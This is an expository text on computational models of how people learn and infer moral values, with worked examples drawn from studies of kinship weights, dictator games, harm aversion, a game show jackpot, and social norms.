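Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents to test whether a learner could recover people's principles. The agents were split into two groups of ten, and each had one relative. The learner observed two kinds of decision. In one, an agent could do nothing or accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit. In the other, an agent chose which of two others would receive a benefit, with no gain or loss to itself. The program drew new amounts for every decision.

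The learner mostly observed decisions by its own relatives and group, as a child would. The researchers examined its beliefs after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. The learner quickly inferred the principles of its relatives and in-group but stayed very uncertain about the out-group, whose members it had seldom observed. It also identified the members of the cooperative community quickly. It took longer to identify personal ties and made more mistakes about them, because each tie involves only two people and few decisions provide evidence about it. All the estimates became more accurate with more observations.

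Even the smallest of these samples averages 25 decisions per agent, and the learner knew the exact costs and benefits of each one. The agents also chose by the rule the learner assumed. The simulation therefore shows that the principles can be recovered under favorable conditions, but it gives little indication of how well a child would do when payoffs are unclear and people do not follow the rule. The researchers did not run a second learner without the group averages, so the case for the hierarchy's advantage rests on the mathematics and on its record in other kinds of learning. The two groups also had similar values, so the simulation does not show how the learner would handle an unfamiliar group whose values differ from its own.

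### From knowing values to adopting them

A child may understand perfectly well that her uncle puts family first without doing so herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add two motives for changing one's own weights. They call the first external alignment: learners move towards the principles of the people they value. Learners choose their weights to maximize

−(the sum, over other people, of α × the squared distance between the learner's weights and that person's weights)

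The learner's best choice is an average of everybody's weights, with each person counted in proportion to their α. But α depends partly on the learner's own principles, so adopting someone's principles can change how much each person's principles count next.

Suppose a girl in Ana's village starts out valuing only her mother, with an attachment φ of 1. Her mother puts a weight of 0.40 on the in-group, the village, and the girl copies this. She now also values the other villagers, at 0.45 each, so their principles begin to influence hers. If there are eight of them, each with an in-group weight of 0.20, her next average in-group weight is 0.26. If her attachment to her mother were 5, it would be 0.32. In the simulations, likewise, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with the caregiver's principles, and those with a weak attachment ended up near their group's average.

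Learners can also attach themselves to a moral exemplar. In the simulations, a strong attachment to an exemplar with saintly, impartial values largely replaced what the learner had learned from the caregiver. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that the mechanism works whatever the exemplar's values are, so a charismatic demagogue could narrow people's concern in the same way. *Moral alchemy* (Magid and Schulz, 2017) provides some human evidence for the general idea, confirming predictions about how norms change within a caring relationship.

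Averaging cannot produce a value that nobody in the society holds already. For that, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduce internal alignment, in which learners revise their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. The learner now maximizes

−(the sum, over other people, of the squared gap between α and the value the principles alone would give that person)

With no special attachments, the gap is zero for everybody and nothing changes. But suppose Ana favors the village and becomes fond of one of ten outsiders, with φ = 1. She values her friend at 1.05, whereas her principles alone would give 0.05. The best compromise raises her weight on all people from 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers her in-group weight from 0.40 to 0.30. Villagers keep their total of 0.45, and the nine outsiders she has no feelings for now count three times as much. If the friendship lasts and she revises again,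 the weight on those nine rises to 0.25.

This widening depends on which principle covers the friend. If Ana has a reciprocal tie with him, she can close much of the gap by giving more weight to direct reciprocity, without valuing the other nine any more. Under the equation, a person can therefore make an exception for a friend and still disregard the friend's group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also point out that observers cannot easily tell a few personal friendships across group lines from real impartiality.

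The mechanism was tested on learners whose caregiver, like everyone else in the society, had narrow values. An attachment to someone in the in-group moved weight from kin to the in-group. An attachment to an outsider who belonged to the cooperative community moved weight to indirect reciprocity. When the outsider did not belong to that community, the learner gave a high weight to all people, because no narrower principle covered the outsider. Hatred had the opposite effect. An impartial learner who came to hate a member of the in-group ended up caring only about kin and direct reciprocity.

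Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate internal alignment with a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay. He may extend his concern to gay people generally. But he could also make an exception for his child and no other gay people, or love his child less. All three would reduce the inconsistency between his love for his child and his attitude toward gay people, but the simulations allow only the first.

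### Change across generations

The researchers then ran the process over many generations. Each new generation observed a biased sample of the previous generation's decisions, inferred the principles behind them and set its own principles by both kinds of alignment. The society began with high weights on kin and in-group and very low weights on indirect reciprocity and all people. In each generation, some learners also formed an attachment to one person besides their caregiver.

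When the computer picked these people at random, about half came from the other group. If 5 per cent of learners formed such an attachment, the society hardly changed. At 15 per cent, it shifted completely to the impartial principles, but only after many generations. At 25 per cent, the impartial principles were dominant after three generations.

Change was much slower when learners formed attachments to people in proportion to how often they met them, since they rarely met members of the other group. At 5 per cent almost nothing changed, and even at 25 per cent the impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others. Without internal alignment, little or nothing changed at any of the three rates, so the attachments had an effect only because learners revised their principles to fit them.

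Exemplars also changed the society's values quickly. An exemplar with impartial values shifted them more when it reached 75 per cent of the agents than when it reached 25 per cent. The shift lasted into later generations but grew only if the exemplar's influence continued after death, as it might through stories.

The last simulation started from an impartial society and gave its members new attachments, mostly within their own group. Their values did not narrow again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a moral ratchet, and explain that an impartial theory already values in-group members, so fondness for one of them creates no inconsistency. This explanation is not quite convincing, because in their equation any attachment creates a gap between feeling and principle, and a higher in-group weight is one way to close it. The ratchet may therefore depend on the settings of the simulation.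 It also holds only for new affection, since hatred did narrow the values of individual learners.

All these results come from simulations that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not fit to human judgments or historical records, although *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later applied the approach to people's judgments about dilemmas. In the simulations, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also set the attachments by hand instead of modelling how they arise. "Three generations" is therefore not an estimate of how fast a real society could change. The contrast between random attachments and those that follow contact is more informative, because it leads to the prediction that concern should widen faster for groups whose members turn up in everybody's family than for groups that live apart. The researchers suggest that a lack of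 continued contact may be why attitudes to race, religion and nationality have changed more slowly than attitudes to women and gay people, but they do not test this.

### What the weights leave out

In the simulations, any consideration can outweigh any other, so an agent will do anything to anyone if the benefits are large enough. Many people, however, believe that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketch an extension that subtracts a penalty from utility when an act breaks a rule, but they do not simulate it. A finite penalty would not make the rule absolute, because a large enough benefit could still outweigh it.

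The model also leaves out proportionality. People think that somebody who worked harder deserves more and that a punishment should fit the offense, but in the model a person's claim depends only on their relationship to the agent. The model also represents welfare as a single number, so it cannot capture some people's refusal to trade certain goods for others, such as a life for money.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that the right weights vary with the situation. A parent may put their own child first at home but owes equal care to all the children when supervising a school trip. An observer who sees the parent only on the trip would underestimate how much the parent values kin. Real people also belong to many overlapping groups, so the observer would have to work out which groups matter in each decision.

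### Learning moral weights from outcomes

External alignment requires a learner to infer somebody else's values before adopting them. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that people can learn moral weights without this step, from how their own decisions turn out. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent does more of whatever has gone better than expected and less of whatever has gone worse. A generic rule of this kind, applied to moral weights, is

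new weight = old weight + learning rate × (outcome − expected outcome)

Suppose a trader gives strangers a weight of 0.10 and offers one of them a fair deal, expecting to gain 3. The trader gains 5 instead, and with a learning rate of 0.05, the weight on strangers rises to 0.20. If the stranger had cheated and the trader had gained only 1, the weight would have fallen to zero.

In *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* (2026), Spiteri and colleagues simulated agents in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and in settings that reward exploiting strangers. The simulations reproduced two patterns observed in real people. In small-scale societies that depend more on market exchange, people give more to an anonymous stranger in the dictator game, where one player decides alone how to divide some money. In Italy, a researcher left stamped letters lying in 188 municipalities,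 and people were more likely to post them where market activity was higher. This held whether or not the name on the letter was typically Italian.

The simulations show that reinforcement could produce these patterns, but other processes could too. Towns with more people in work differ from other towns in many ways. Children who grow up in market towns also see adults treat strangers fairly every day, so external alignment would predict more generous adults there too. An experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, which Spiteri and colleagues cite, avoids the problem of differences between towns. Participants became more generous, including towards new people, in an environment where cooperation was rewarded, and more selfish where it was not. But those in the rewarding environment also saw more cooperation from others, so they could have learned from the rewards or from other people's behaviour.

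There is better evidence that people can learn from outcomes without someone to copy. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, ran four experiments with 2,328 participants. Participants faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and cost-benefit reasoning favored the other. They saw the results of each decision before making the next, but nobody praised, blamed or instructed them. For some participants, the cost-benefit option always turned out well. In the first experiment, the share of them who chose it rose from 52 per cent on the first dilemma to 68 per cent on the last. For the others, following the rule always turned out well, and the share who chose the cost-benefit option fell from 56 to 44 per cent.

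However, these participants were learning how to decide, not how much a given person matters. In Maier and colleagues' theory, the reward is the participant's own judgment of whether the decision was morally good. To make that judgment, the participant must already value the people affected, so the experiments don't explain where those values come from.

Experiments in *Selective attention can bias moral learning from consequences* (Spiteri and Lieder, 2024) bear more directly on moral weights. Participants imagined running a company with $100,000 to divide between its pension fund and a malaria charity, read about the results, and then divided $200,000. All groups first gave the charity about 30 per cent. The second time, participants who had read about the children they had saved and could have saved gave 36 per cent, while those who had read about the employees' retirement gave 27 per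 cent. What people learn from an outcome thus seems to depend on whose outcome they attend to, and *Selective Attention Can Bias Prosocial Learning From Consequences* reaches the same conclusion from a series of experiments. But participants could also take the passage about the children as a hint about what a good person would do. They may have inferred the writer's values, which is closer to external alignment.

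*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports an experiment in which 200 people first accepted or rejected splits of money for themselves, where a rejection left both players with nothing. They then made the same kind of decision for a "Teacher" and learned after each one what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of them, the Teacher rejected even unfair splits in the Teacher's own favor. When these participants decided for themselves again, they were more likely than the other participants to reject splits that unfairly favored them, even though this lost them money. A model in which participants inferred how much the Teacher disliked each kind of inequality fitted their learning better than a simple reinforcement model did.

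The journal's editors rated this evidence incomplete, because fading guilt among people who had the more selfish Teacher may partly explain the difference between the groups. The losing model also attached a separate value to accepting or rejecting each offer. Spiteri and colleagues' model attaches values to kinds of people, which would let it generalize better, so the experiment does not rule it out.

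To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to make other people's values point one way and the learner's own outcomes the other.

| Situation | Inference and alignment | Reinforcement from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the learner loves keeps giving to strangers and losing by it, while the learner only watches | Concern for strangers rises | No rise |
| The learner cooperates with strangers and profits, but knows that a computer picks the strangers' moves | No change, unless an attachment forms | Concern for strangers rises |
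| The learner trusts a well-meaning stranger, but bad luck turns the exchange into a loss | Concern may rise, if the learner comes to like the stranger | Concern for strangers falls |

Internal alignment complicates the second and third cases because its attachments can come from any source, including pleasant dealings with strangers. A learner's growing fondness for somebody could therefore explain a rise in concern after a profitable exchange. To test this, experimenters would need to measure attachments separately, before and after the exchange. A rise in concern for strangers with no change in attachments would favor reinforcement, while a rise only in people who had become attached to a particular stranger would favor internal alignment.

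## Inferring concern for others from choices about money and pain

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their learner on simulated villagers and gave it the villagers' exact costs and benefits. Experiments with real observers are often prediction games, in which a participant watches someone choose and then predicts that person's next choice, sometimes for dozens of rounds. The predictions show what the participant has learned about the other person's motives. One choice is rarely enough to identify a motive, because someone who gives away half a sum of money may care about the recipient, dislike having more than other people, or want to look generous.

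### Altruism, envy and guilt

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, give each of these concerns except the wish to look generous its own place in the utility. They use a form of the dictator game in which a chooser picks one of two options. Each option brings a payoff to the chooser and a payoff to another player, who has no say. An option is worth

U = s × own^γ + a × other^γ − e × max(other − own, 0)^γ − g × max(own − other, 0)^γ

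"Own" and "other" are the two payoffs, and the weights s, a, e and g stand for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. Envy is a dislike of having less than the other player. Guilt is a dislike of having more, even if the chooser did nothing to cause the gap. The exponent γ bends the scale, so that when γ is above 1, doubling a payoff or gap more than doubles its effect. Any of the four weights can be negative. A chooser with negative altruism wants the other player to do badly, and one with negative guilt enjoys being ahead.

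The observer starts with a prior over every combination of weights. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centered on what the observer expects of people in general, and it is wider if the observer is less sure. After each choice, the observer updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the same person's next choice. The likelihood comes from the softmax rule, with the earlier β replaced by a temperature τ = 1/β, so a higher temperature means noisier choices.

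How fast an observer learns depends heavily on the width of their prior. Stanley and colleagues paired simulated choosers with simulated predictors for 25 rounds. For predictors with the widest priors, final estimates of altruism correlated with the choosers' real altruism at 0.79 to 0.91. For those with the narrowest priors, the correlations were negative, so these predictors had not learned which choosers were more altruistic.

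### Why dividing a fixed sum hides the motive

In the usual dictator game, the chooser divides a fixed sum. Every unit given away then does two things at once: it raises the other player's payoff by 1, and it changes the gap between the players by 2. If the chooser is ahead and γ is 1, giving away one more unit changes the chooser's utility by

−s + a + 2g

An observer can learn the sum a + 2g from such choices, but not how much of it is altruism and how much is guilt.

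Suppose Ruth and Omar both have a self-interest of 0.5. Ruth has an altruism of 0.6 and no guilt, and Omar has a guilt of 0.3 and no altruism, so a + 2g is 0.6 for both. An observer starts out believing the two motives are equally likely. The table gives the probability that each chooser picks the more generous option, with a temperature of 1, and what the observer believes afterwards.

| Generous option, and the alternative (own, other) | Ruth, altruism | Omar, guilt | Belief in altruism after a generous choice |
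|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) instead of (5, 1) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| (2, 5) instead of (2, 2) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In the first row, both options add up to 6, so the observer learns nothing about which motive is at work. In the second row, the totals differ. Ruth prefers the option that gives the other player 5, whereas Omar only minds being ahead. He isn't ahead in either option, so he would choose at random. Three generous choices of this kind would raise the observer's belief in altruism to 0.83.

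Stanley and colleagues argue that using fixed sums has distorted the older literature, because a model without a term for altruism attributes any altruism to a dislike of inequality, and a model without a term for inequality makes the opposite error. Varying the payoffs is not always enough to fix this. If a single term covers the whole gap, subtracting for every unit the chooser is ahead and adding for every unit behind, the observer can absorb it into s and a without changing any prediction. The model needs separate terms for envy and guilt before an observer can use the choices to distinguish them from altruism.

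### Predicting four programmed agents

To test the model against human observers, the researchers had 83 students predict the choices of four programmed agents. The utilitarian agent counted both players' payoffs equally, and the selfish one counted only its own. The competitive agent added its own payoff and subtracted the other player's. The masochistic agent preferred to lower its own payoff. Because these motives were simple, the observer model needed only two weights, one for self-interest and one for altruism.

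Single choices left the students with several candidates:

| Effect of an option on (chooser, other) | Agents that take it |
|---|---|
| (−2, +4) | Utilitarian, masochistic |
| (+2, +4) | Utilitarian, selfish |
| (+2, −4) | Selfish, competitive |
| (−2, −4) | Competitive, masochistic |

An agent that accepts a loss of 2 to give another player 4 might be generous or might like losing. If it also accepts a gain of 2 that gives the other player 4, it is utilitarian. In each of 160 rounds, a student saw an agent choose in one game and then predicted its choice in another, usually with different payoffs. The students never learned whether their predictions were right, so they could not adjust them to match what the experimenters considered a good answer.

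Stanley and colleagues scored each model by its loss, which adds up −ln(p) over the students' predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to each prediction. A prediction given even odds adds 0.69 to the loss and one given a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The right-hand column below converts each total into a typical probability per prediction (a geometric mean). The row for even odds is a calculation added for comparison.

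| Model of the student | Loss | Typical probability given to the student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous weights, updated after each choice | 5,811 | 0.65 |
| Best model with a few discrete types | about 8,470 | 0.53 |
| Even odds on every prediction | 9,205 | 0.50 |
| Continuous weights, no learning | 10,684 | 0.45 |
| Only the latest choice, no memory | 12,058 | 0.40 |
| Chance, as reported | 13,272 | 0.37 |
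| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 | 0.33 |
| Familiar types, such as altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 | 0.28 |
| The four real types, in their real proportions | 17,381 | 0.27 |

The reported loss for the chance model is puzzling. Stanley and colleagues say this model gives all choices equal probability, and they report its average loss over 1,000 runs. But 83 students making 160 predictions each gives 13,280 predictions, and giving even odds on all of them would produce a loss of 9,205 in every run, so there would be no need for an average. The reported loss is almost exactly 1 per prediction, which is the average loss if a program draws a new probability between 0 and 1 at random each time. Stanley and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it would explain both the figure and the repeated runs.

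The model with continuous weights still does well compared with predicting even odds for every answer, but the two models without cumulative learning do worse than that baseline. For the model without learning, this should not have been possible. The researchers fitted it to each student separately, and with both of its weights at zero it would have predicted even odds, so a successful fit would have had a loss of at most 9,205. Either the fitting did not find the best weights, or the reported losses include something besides the probabilities of the students' answers. Until that is clear, the exact size of the gaps between the models deserves little trust.

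### Types of people or degrees of motive

Stanley and colleagues take the result as evidence that people place others on continuous scales rather than sorting them into types such as "good" and "evil". The comparison with the three named type models is weak support for this, because the continuous model had a prior fitted to each student, while the type models used the same fixed priors for everyone. Fixed priors could not match the predictions of a student who began with an unusual expectation or learned slowly.

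The model that knew the four real types scored poorly because it becomes nearly certain of an agent's type after a few choices, and is then penalized heavily whenever a real student is still unsure or makes a slip. Its score shows that the students did not start with perfect knowledge, as expected, but they could still have had some types in mind.

The researchers also tried several thousand other ways of dividing the motives into types, and the best of these had a loss of about 8,470. This model is a fairer comparison and does better than a coin toss, but its loss is still about 2,660 higher than the continuous model's. A standard penalty for the extra fitted parameters, even at six per student, would add only about 2,400 to the continuous model's loss. However, the penalty doesn't show how well a type model would have done with separate priors for each student.

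The continuous model actually runs on a grid, normally with 21 values for each weight, and Stanley and colleagues report similar results with only five. Fine resolution therefore does not explain the model's success. But a five-by-five grid is a list of 25 types, so the experiment gives weaker evidence that students thought of other people's motives as continuous than that they learned from what they saw and began with different expectations.

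### What students valued and what they expected

In a second experiment, 73 students played the game with one another in groups of four to eight, sometimes choosing and sometimes predicting. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible games. Players had eight seconds to respond, and predictors then saw what the chooser had done. They also knew how likely they were to meet the same player again.

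Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions on these data. The best one, after a penalty for complexity, had the four weights above and three exponents, one for self-interest, one for altruism and one shared by envy and guilt. It applied the first two exponents to the differences between the options' payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. Removing altruism worsened the score by 442 points and merging envy with guilt worsened it by 233, where 10 points usually count as decisive. To speed up the search, Stanley and colleagues treated predictors as if they never updated their beliefs, so the results are better evidence about which motives people have than about how observers learn them. A second function, which measures payoffs against the middle value of 3, described 37 of the 73 students better than the best-scoring one.

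The winning formula was then fitted separately to the students' own choices and to the expectations they brought to their predictions.

| Average weight | What choosers valued | What predictors expected at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors expected choosers to be less selfish and more altruistic than they actually were. They also expected choosers to mind mostly being worse off than others, but choosers mostly minded being better off.

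Taken together, the weights give a slightly different picture from the altruism row alone. When a chooser is ahead, one more point for the other player is worth the altruism weight plus the guilt weight. Without the exponents, this sum is 0.30 for the average chooser, while predictors expected 0.11. When the chooser is behind, the same point is worth the altruism weight minus the envy weight, which is 0.03, while predictors expected −0.05. The students overestimated how much others cared in general but underestimated how much they cared about somebody worse off. Stanley and colleagues suggest calling this guilt "conditional altruism", a willingness to raise others to one's own level and no further.

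The researchers found no evidence that students assumed others were like themselves. Students' own weights did not significantly predict the weights they expected in others, and the correlation for altruism was 0.03. But noisy estimates could hide a modest link. When the researchers simulated choosers with known weights and tried to recover them, the recovered values correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for altruism but only 0.60 for guilt.

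The same noise is a reason to be cautious about their most striking claim, that a third of choosers had negative altruism, meaning they took some pleasure in others' losses. Average altruism was close to zero, so small errors would push many mildly altruistic people below zero. A chooser with slightly negative altruism would also help anyone who was worse off if they had strong guilt. The choices depended on more than the payoffs, since a player who expects to meet somebody again has a reason to be generous or to punish. The players earned course credit whatever they chose, so they gave up only points by being generous.

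### The price of another person's pain

In 2018, Siegel, Mathys, Rutledge and Crockett introduced a task in which an observer watches agents decide how many painful electric shocks to give another person in return for money. Each decision is between fewer shocks for less money and more shocks for more money. The observer has to infer how much money the agent requires for each additional shock.

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, set out the choice model behind this work. The value of the more harmful option is

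V(harm) = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

and the softmax rule turns V into the probability of choosing it. The number κ is harm aversion. At κ = 0 the agent considers only the money, and at κ = 1 only the shocks. An agent is indifferent when the two terms are equal, which happens when the money offered per shock is κ ÷ (1 − κ). With κ at 0.50, one extra shock costs one unit of money. With κ at 0.75 it costs three.

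An observer learns most from offers that pay more per shock than one candidate agent requires but less than another does. Suppose a callous agent has a κ of 0.30 and a scrupulous one a κ of 0.70, both are equally likely, and β is 0.5. If the offer is 10 units of money for 10 extra shocks, the callous agent accepts with a probability of 0.88 and the scrupulous one with a probability of 0.12, so an acceptance raises the observer's belief that the agent is callous from 0.50 to 0.88. If the offer is 20 units for 2 shocks, both agents would probably accept, so an acceptance raises that belief only to 0.52.

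When people make these choices themselves, they tend to ask for more money to shock a stranger than to take the same shocks. Yu and colleagues report that this pattern appeared in several studies and that an independent group found it with a different task. The students in the dictator game, by contrast, gave their own payoff far more weight than the other player's. Causing pain differs from failing to pass on a gain, and people may fear guilt or blame for causing it. An observer who learned how much weight someone gives to others from choices about gains could therefore badly misjudge how that person would act when a choice would cause others pain.

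The exchange rate also does not show why an agent turns money down. The agent may be especially troubled by another person's pain, or may value money less when it comes from causing that pain. Yu and colleagues describe a brain imaging study that supports the second explanation. In people who were more reluctant to harm others than themselves, the dorsal striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, responded less to money gained from someone else's shocks. Differences in the brain's response to the other person's pain were not associated with this reluctance.

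In the same study, participants judging such choices blamed an agent more when the harmful option added more shocks, and less when it brought more profit. A larger profit seems to partly excuse the harm, as one would expect from the choice model, because an agent who gives shocks for a large sum may still dislike hurting people, whereas one who does it for very little probably doesn't.

### Why beliefs about bad agents change faster

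In the prediction task, participants predict the choices of two agents, called Decider A and Decider B. The "good" agent demands much more money per shock than the "bad" one. Participants see what the agent chose after each prediction, and after every third choice they rate how nasty or nice the agent is and how certain they feel. In the 2018 study, people were less certain about the bad agent's character and revised their beliefs about it more quickly.

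A simple account of such learning applies the earlier reinforcement learning rule to the observer's estimate of κ. After each new choice, the observer adjusts the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, and this fraction is the learning rate.

In the Bayesian version, the learning rate depends on how sure the observer is. If both the belief and the evidence follow bell curves, it is

learning rate = uncertainty of belief ÷ (uncertainty of belief + uncertainty of evidence)

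where the uncertainties are variances. (The model fitted to participants is more elaborate, but works on this principle.) Suppose an observer estimates κ at 0.30, and a new choice suggests 0.50 with a variance of 0.04. If the belief also has a variance of 0.04, the learning rate is 0.50 and the estimate moves to 0.40. If the observer is more confident, with a variance of 0.01, the rate is 0.20 and the estimate moves only to 0.34.

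*A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Siegel, Curwell-Parry et al., 2020) compared three models of how participants learn in this task. One had a learning rate that changed with uncertainty, another had a fixed rate, and the third had separate fixed rates for helpful and harmful choices. The model with the changing rate explained participants' predictions best. This counts against the idea that people simply react more strongly to harmful choices than to helpful ones, which the third model would have captured.

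Bayes' rule applies equally to both agents, so people's greater uncertainty about the bad agent must come from something they assume about bad behavior. They might believe that cruel people are less consistent than kind ones, or that somebody who behaves badly may have a reason they cannot see. Or they may expect decency, so the bad agent surprises them more. But Siegel and colleagues report that healthy adults put more weight on new information about the bad agent even when experimenters in earlier studies had given them other expectations, and they found the same in their own comparison group of 106 people.

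Siegel and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry helps people maintain relationships. Everyone sometimes treats a friend badly, and an observer who is unsure of a bad impression can drop it when the friend behaves better. This is still a hypothesis, because the task involves strangers whom the participant never meets and does not measure forgiveness.

To look for a link with real relationships, the 2020 study tested people with borderline personality disorder, who often have stormy relationships and find it hard to forgive. Twenty-three had completed a form of group therapy called a democratic therapeutic community, and 20 had not received it. On average, the 20 rated the agents about as nice or nasty as the comparison group did. But they were more certain about the bad agent and slower to change their minds about it, and somewhat quicker to change their minds about the good one. The difference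 in learning rate between the agents was about half its usual size. They also expected worse of people from the start, so the good agent may have surprised them more.

The treated participants were less certain about the bad agent and learned about it faster than the untreated ones, but the therapy may not have caused these differences. The researchers did not assign people to it at random, and those who found it unhelpful could leave, so people with more flexible beliefs may have been more likely to finish. The groups were also small, and the comparison group did the task online while the patients did it in a laboratory. The finding that people without the disorder learn faster about bad agents is better supported, because it appeared in 2018 and again in this larger group.

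### Sharing a jackpot in public

The choosers in these tasks had no audience to impress, but on the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players decide on camera what to do with a jackpot. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would have no reason to split, since stealing never pays less, yet real players split about half the time.

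Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled what an observer infers from such a choice. They begin with a version in which nobody is watching. The player's utility for an outcome is

U = m × v(money won − money expected) − A × v(amount ahead) − D × v(amount behind)

The weight m represents concern for money. A represents dislike of ending up ahead of the other player, and D dislike of ending up behind, like guilt and envy in the dictator game. The function v is roughly logarithmic because an extra thousand dollars matters less when the jackpot is large. Since the player does not know what the other will do, they average the utility over the other player's two possible choices.

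A simplified case, with v left out, a jackpot of 1 and no prior expectation about winnings, shows why the player's beliefs matter. Let p be the probability that the other player splits. The advantage of splitting over stealing is then

p × (A − m ÷ 2) − (1 − p) × D

A player with m = 0.5, A = 0.7 and D = 0.3 tends to split when p = 0.8, where the advantage of splitting is 0.30, but leans towards stealing when p = 0.3, where it is −0.075. An observer who sees somebody steal should therefore allow for distrust as well as greed. An observer who sees somebody split can infer that the player dislikes taking more than a fair share and probably expected the other to split too.

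The utility function has no separate term for altruism. If the other player splits, the only question is how to divide a fixed sum, so altruism would look the same as a dislike of being ahead. Choices would distinguish the two motives only when a player expected the other to steal, because an altruist might then split anyway and let the other player have the money. The preference for fairness in the model may therefore include some altruism.

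Houlihan and colleagues account for the audience by putting one inverse planning model inside another. The player imagines what a rational observer would conclude about m, A and D from each possible choice, and cares about those conclusions. In the model, players want to seem less interested in money and more averse to both kinds of inequality. Three further weights set how much each part of this reputation matters to them. Because a player may split to look fair rather than to be fair, splitting in public is weaker evidence of fairness than splitting in private.

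Online participants read about players who had split or stolen and rated the players' likely motives and beliefs. They thought that players who split cared less about money, had a stronger dislike of being ahead and minded being behind less. They also thought these players cared more about not looking greedy, whereas players who stole cared more about looking like tough competitors. The model's inferences were very similar. This is partly because the researchers based its prior on people's ratings, but the model still had to predict how the choice would change those ratings.

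### From inferred motives to expected emotions

Ratings of motives are a direct but rather artificial measure, since people seldom put a number on someone's dislike of inequality. Houlihan and colleagues therefore also asked observers how strongly a player would feel each of 20 emotions, including joy, envy, guilt and relief, once both choices were known. If observers had inferred a player's motives, those inferences should affect the emotions they predicted.

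The model first infers the player's weights and beliefs from their choice. It then calculates how good the result was for somebody with those weights, how far it differed from what the player expected, and how much better or worse things would have been if either player had chosen differently. Finally, it turns these 19 quantities into emotions with a formula learned from 554 observers' answers. For instance, envy rises when a player who hates being behind ends up further behind than expected.

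A separate group of 1,512 observers provided the test. They saw 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city council member about to run for the state senate. Houlihan and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which works like a correlation but also falls if the predictions are too high or too low overall. They compared the full model with two reduced ones:

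| | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how a player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

Inverse planning has only a modest lead in the overall figures. Much of what people expect follows from the outcome alone. For example, anyone can guess that a player who loses a fortune will be disappointed. The right-hand column is a harder test because it compares different people with the same outcome. Observers thought the engineer minded being taken advantage of more than the council member did, and they expected the engineer to feel more envy after splitting with somebody who stole. The full model, given other participants' ratings of each player's motives, captured a fair part of such differences, while the reduced models captured almost none. Observers often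 disagreed about individual players, which limits how well any model could do.

Observers clearly consider motives other than money. For the same jackpot, they expected a player who split and took half to feel about as much joy as one who stole and took it all, which a model of money alone cannot explain. But the money-only model also left out every comparison with what might have happened, and used 2 quantities instead of 19. Its low score therefore overstates the importance of social motives by an unknown amount. Because it left out fairness and reputation together, it also does not measure how much reputation adds once fairness is in the model.

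Houlihan and colleagues set out to describe what observers expect players to feel, and did not check these expectations against what players really felt.

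## Inferring shared norms from what people do and avoid

Houlihan and colleagues assumed that players who split the jackpot dislike taking more than a fair share, or want to look as if they do. But a player may want all the money and still believe that stealing it is wrong. Similarly, somebody who walks past a bowl with one apple left may not want an apple, or may want it badly but hold back because people there don't take the last one. In the second case, the person is following a norm that applies to everybody in the group, whatever they want.

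Someone who leaves the last apple may be following a norm or may just dislike apples, so the observer needs to watch several people. If people with different tastes all leave the last apple, a shared norm explains this better than all of them happening to dislike apples.

### Three people and the last apple

A simple model treats the norm as a cost that every agent faces:

U(taking the last apple) = v − c × N

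Here v is how much the person wants the apple. N is 1 if the group has a norm against taking it and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the penalty for breaking the norm, the kind that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketched. Each person has their own v, but N is the same for everyone in the group.

Suppose half of all people like apples (v = 2) and half dislike them (v = −2), the norm costs 4 to break, and leaving the apple is worth 0. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives these probabilities of leaving it:

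| Person | No norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Likes apples | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dislikes apples | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Taste unknown to the observer | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The observer initially assigns a probability of 0.20 to the norm existing. Over three days, Dina, Emil and Farah each leave the last apple, and the probability rises to 0.32, 0.47 and 0.62. After the first day, the observer also lowers the probability that Dina likes apples from 0.50 to 0.23. It rises back to 0.34 once Emil and Farah have left the last apple too, because the norm now accounts for part of Dina's restraint.

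An observer who knows people's tastes learns faster. If Dina has eaten an apple from a full bowl every day for a month, seeing her leave the last one raises the observer's belief in a norm from 0.20 to 0.65, more than seeing three strangers leave it would. If she is known to hate apples, the belief rises only to 0.22. Violations also change the belief a lot. If a fourth person took the last apple after the three strangers had left it, the belief would fall from 0.62 to 0.17.

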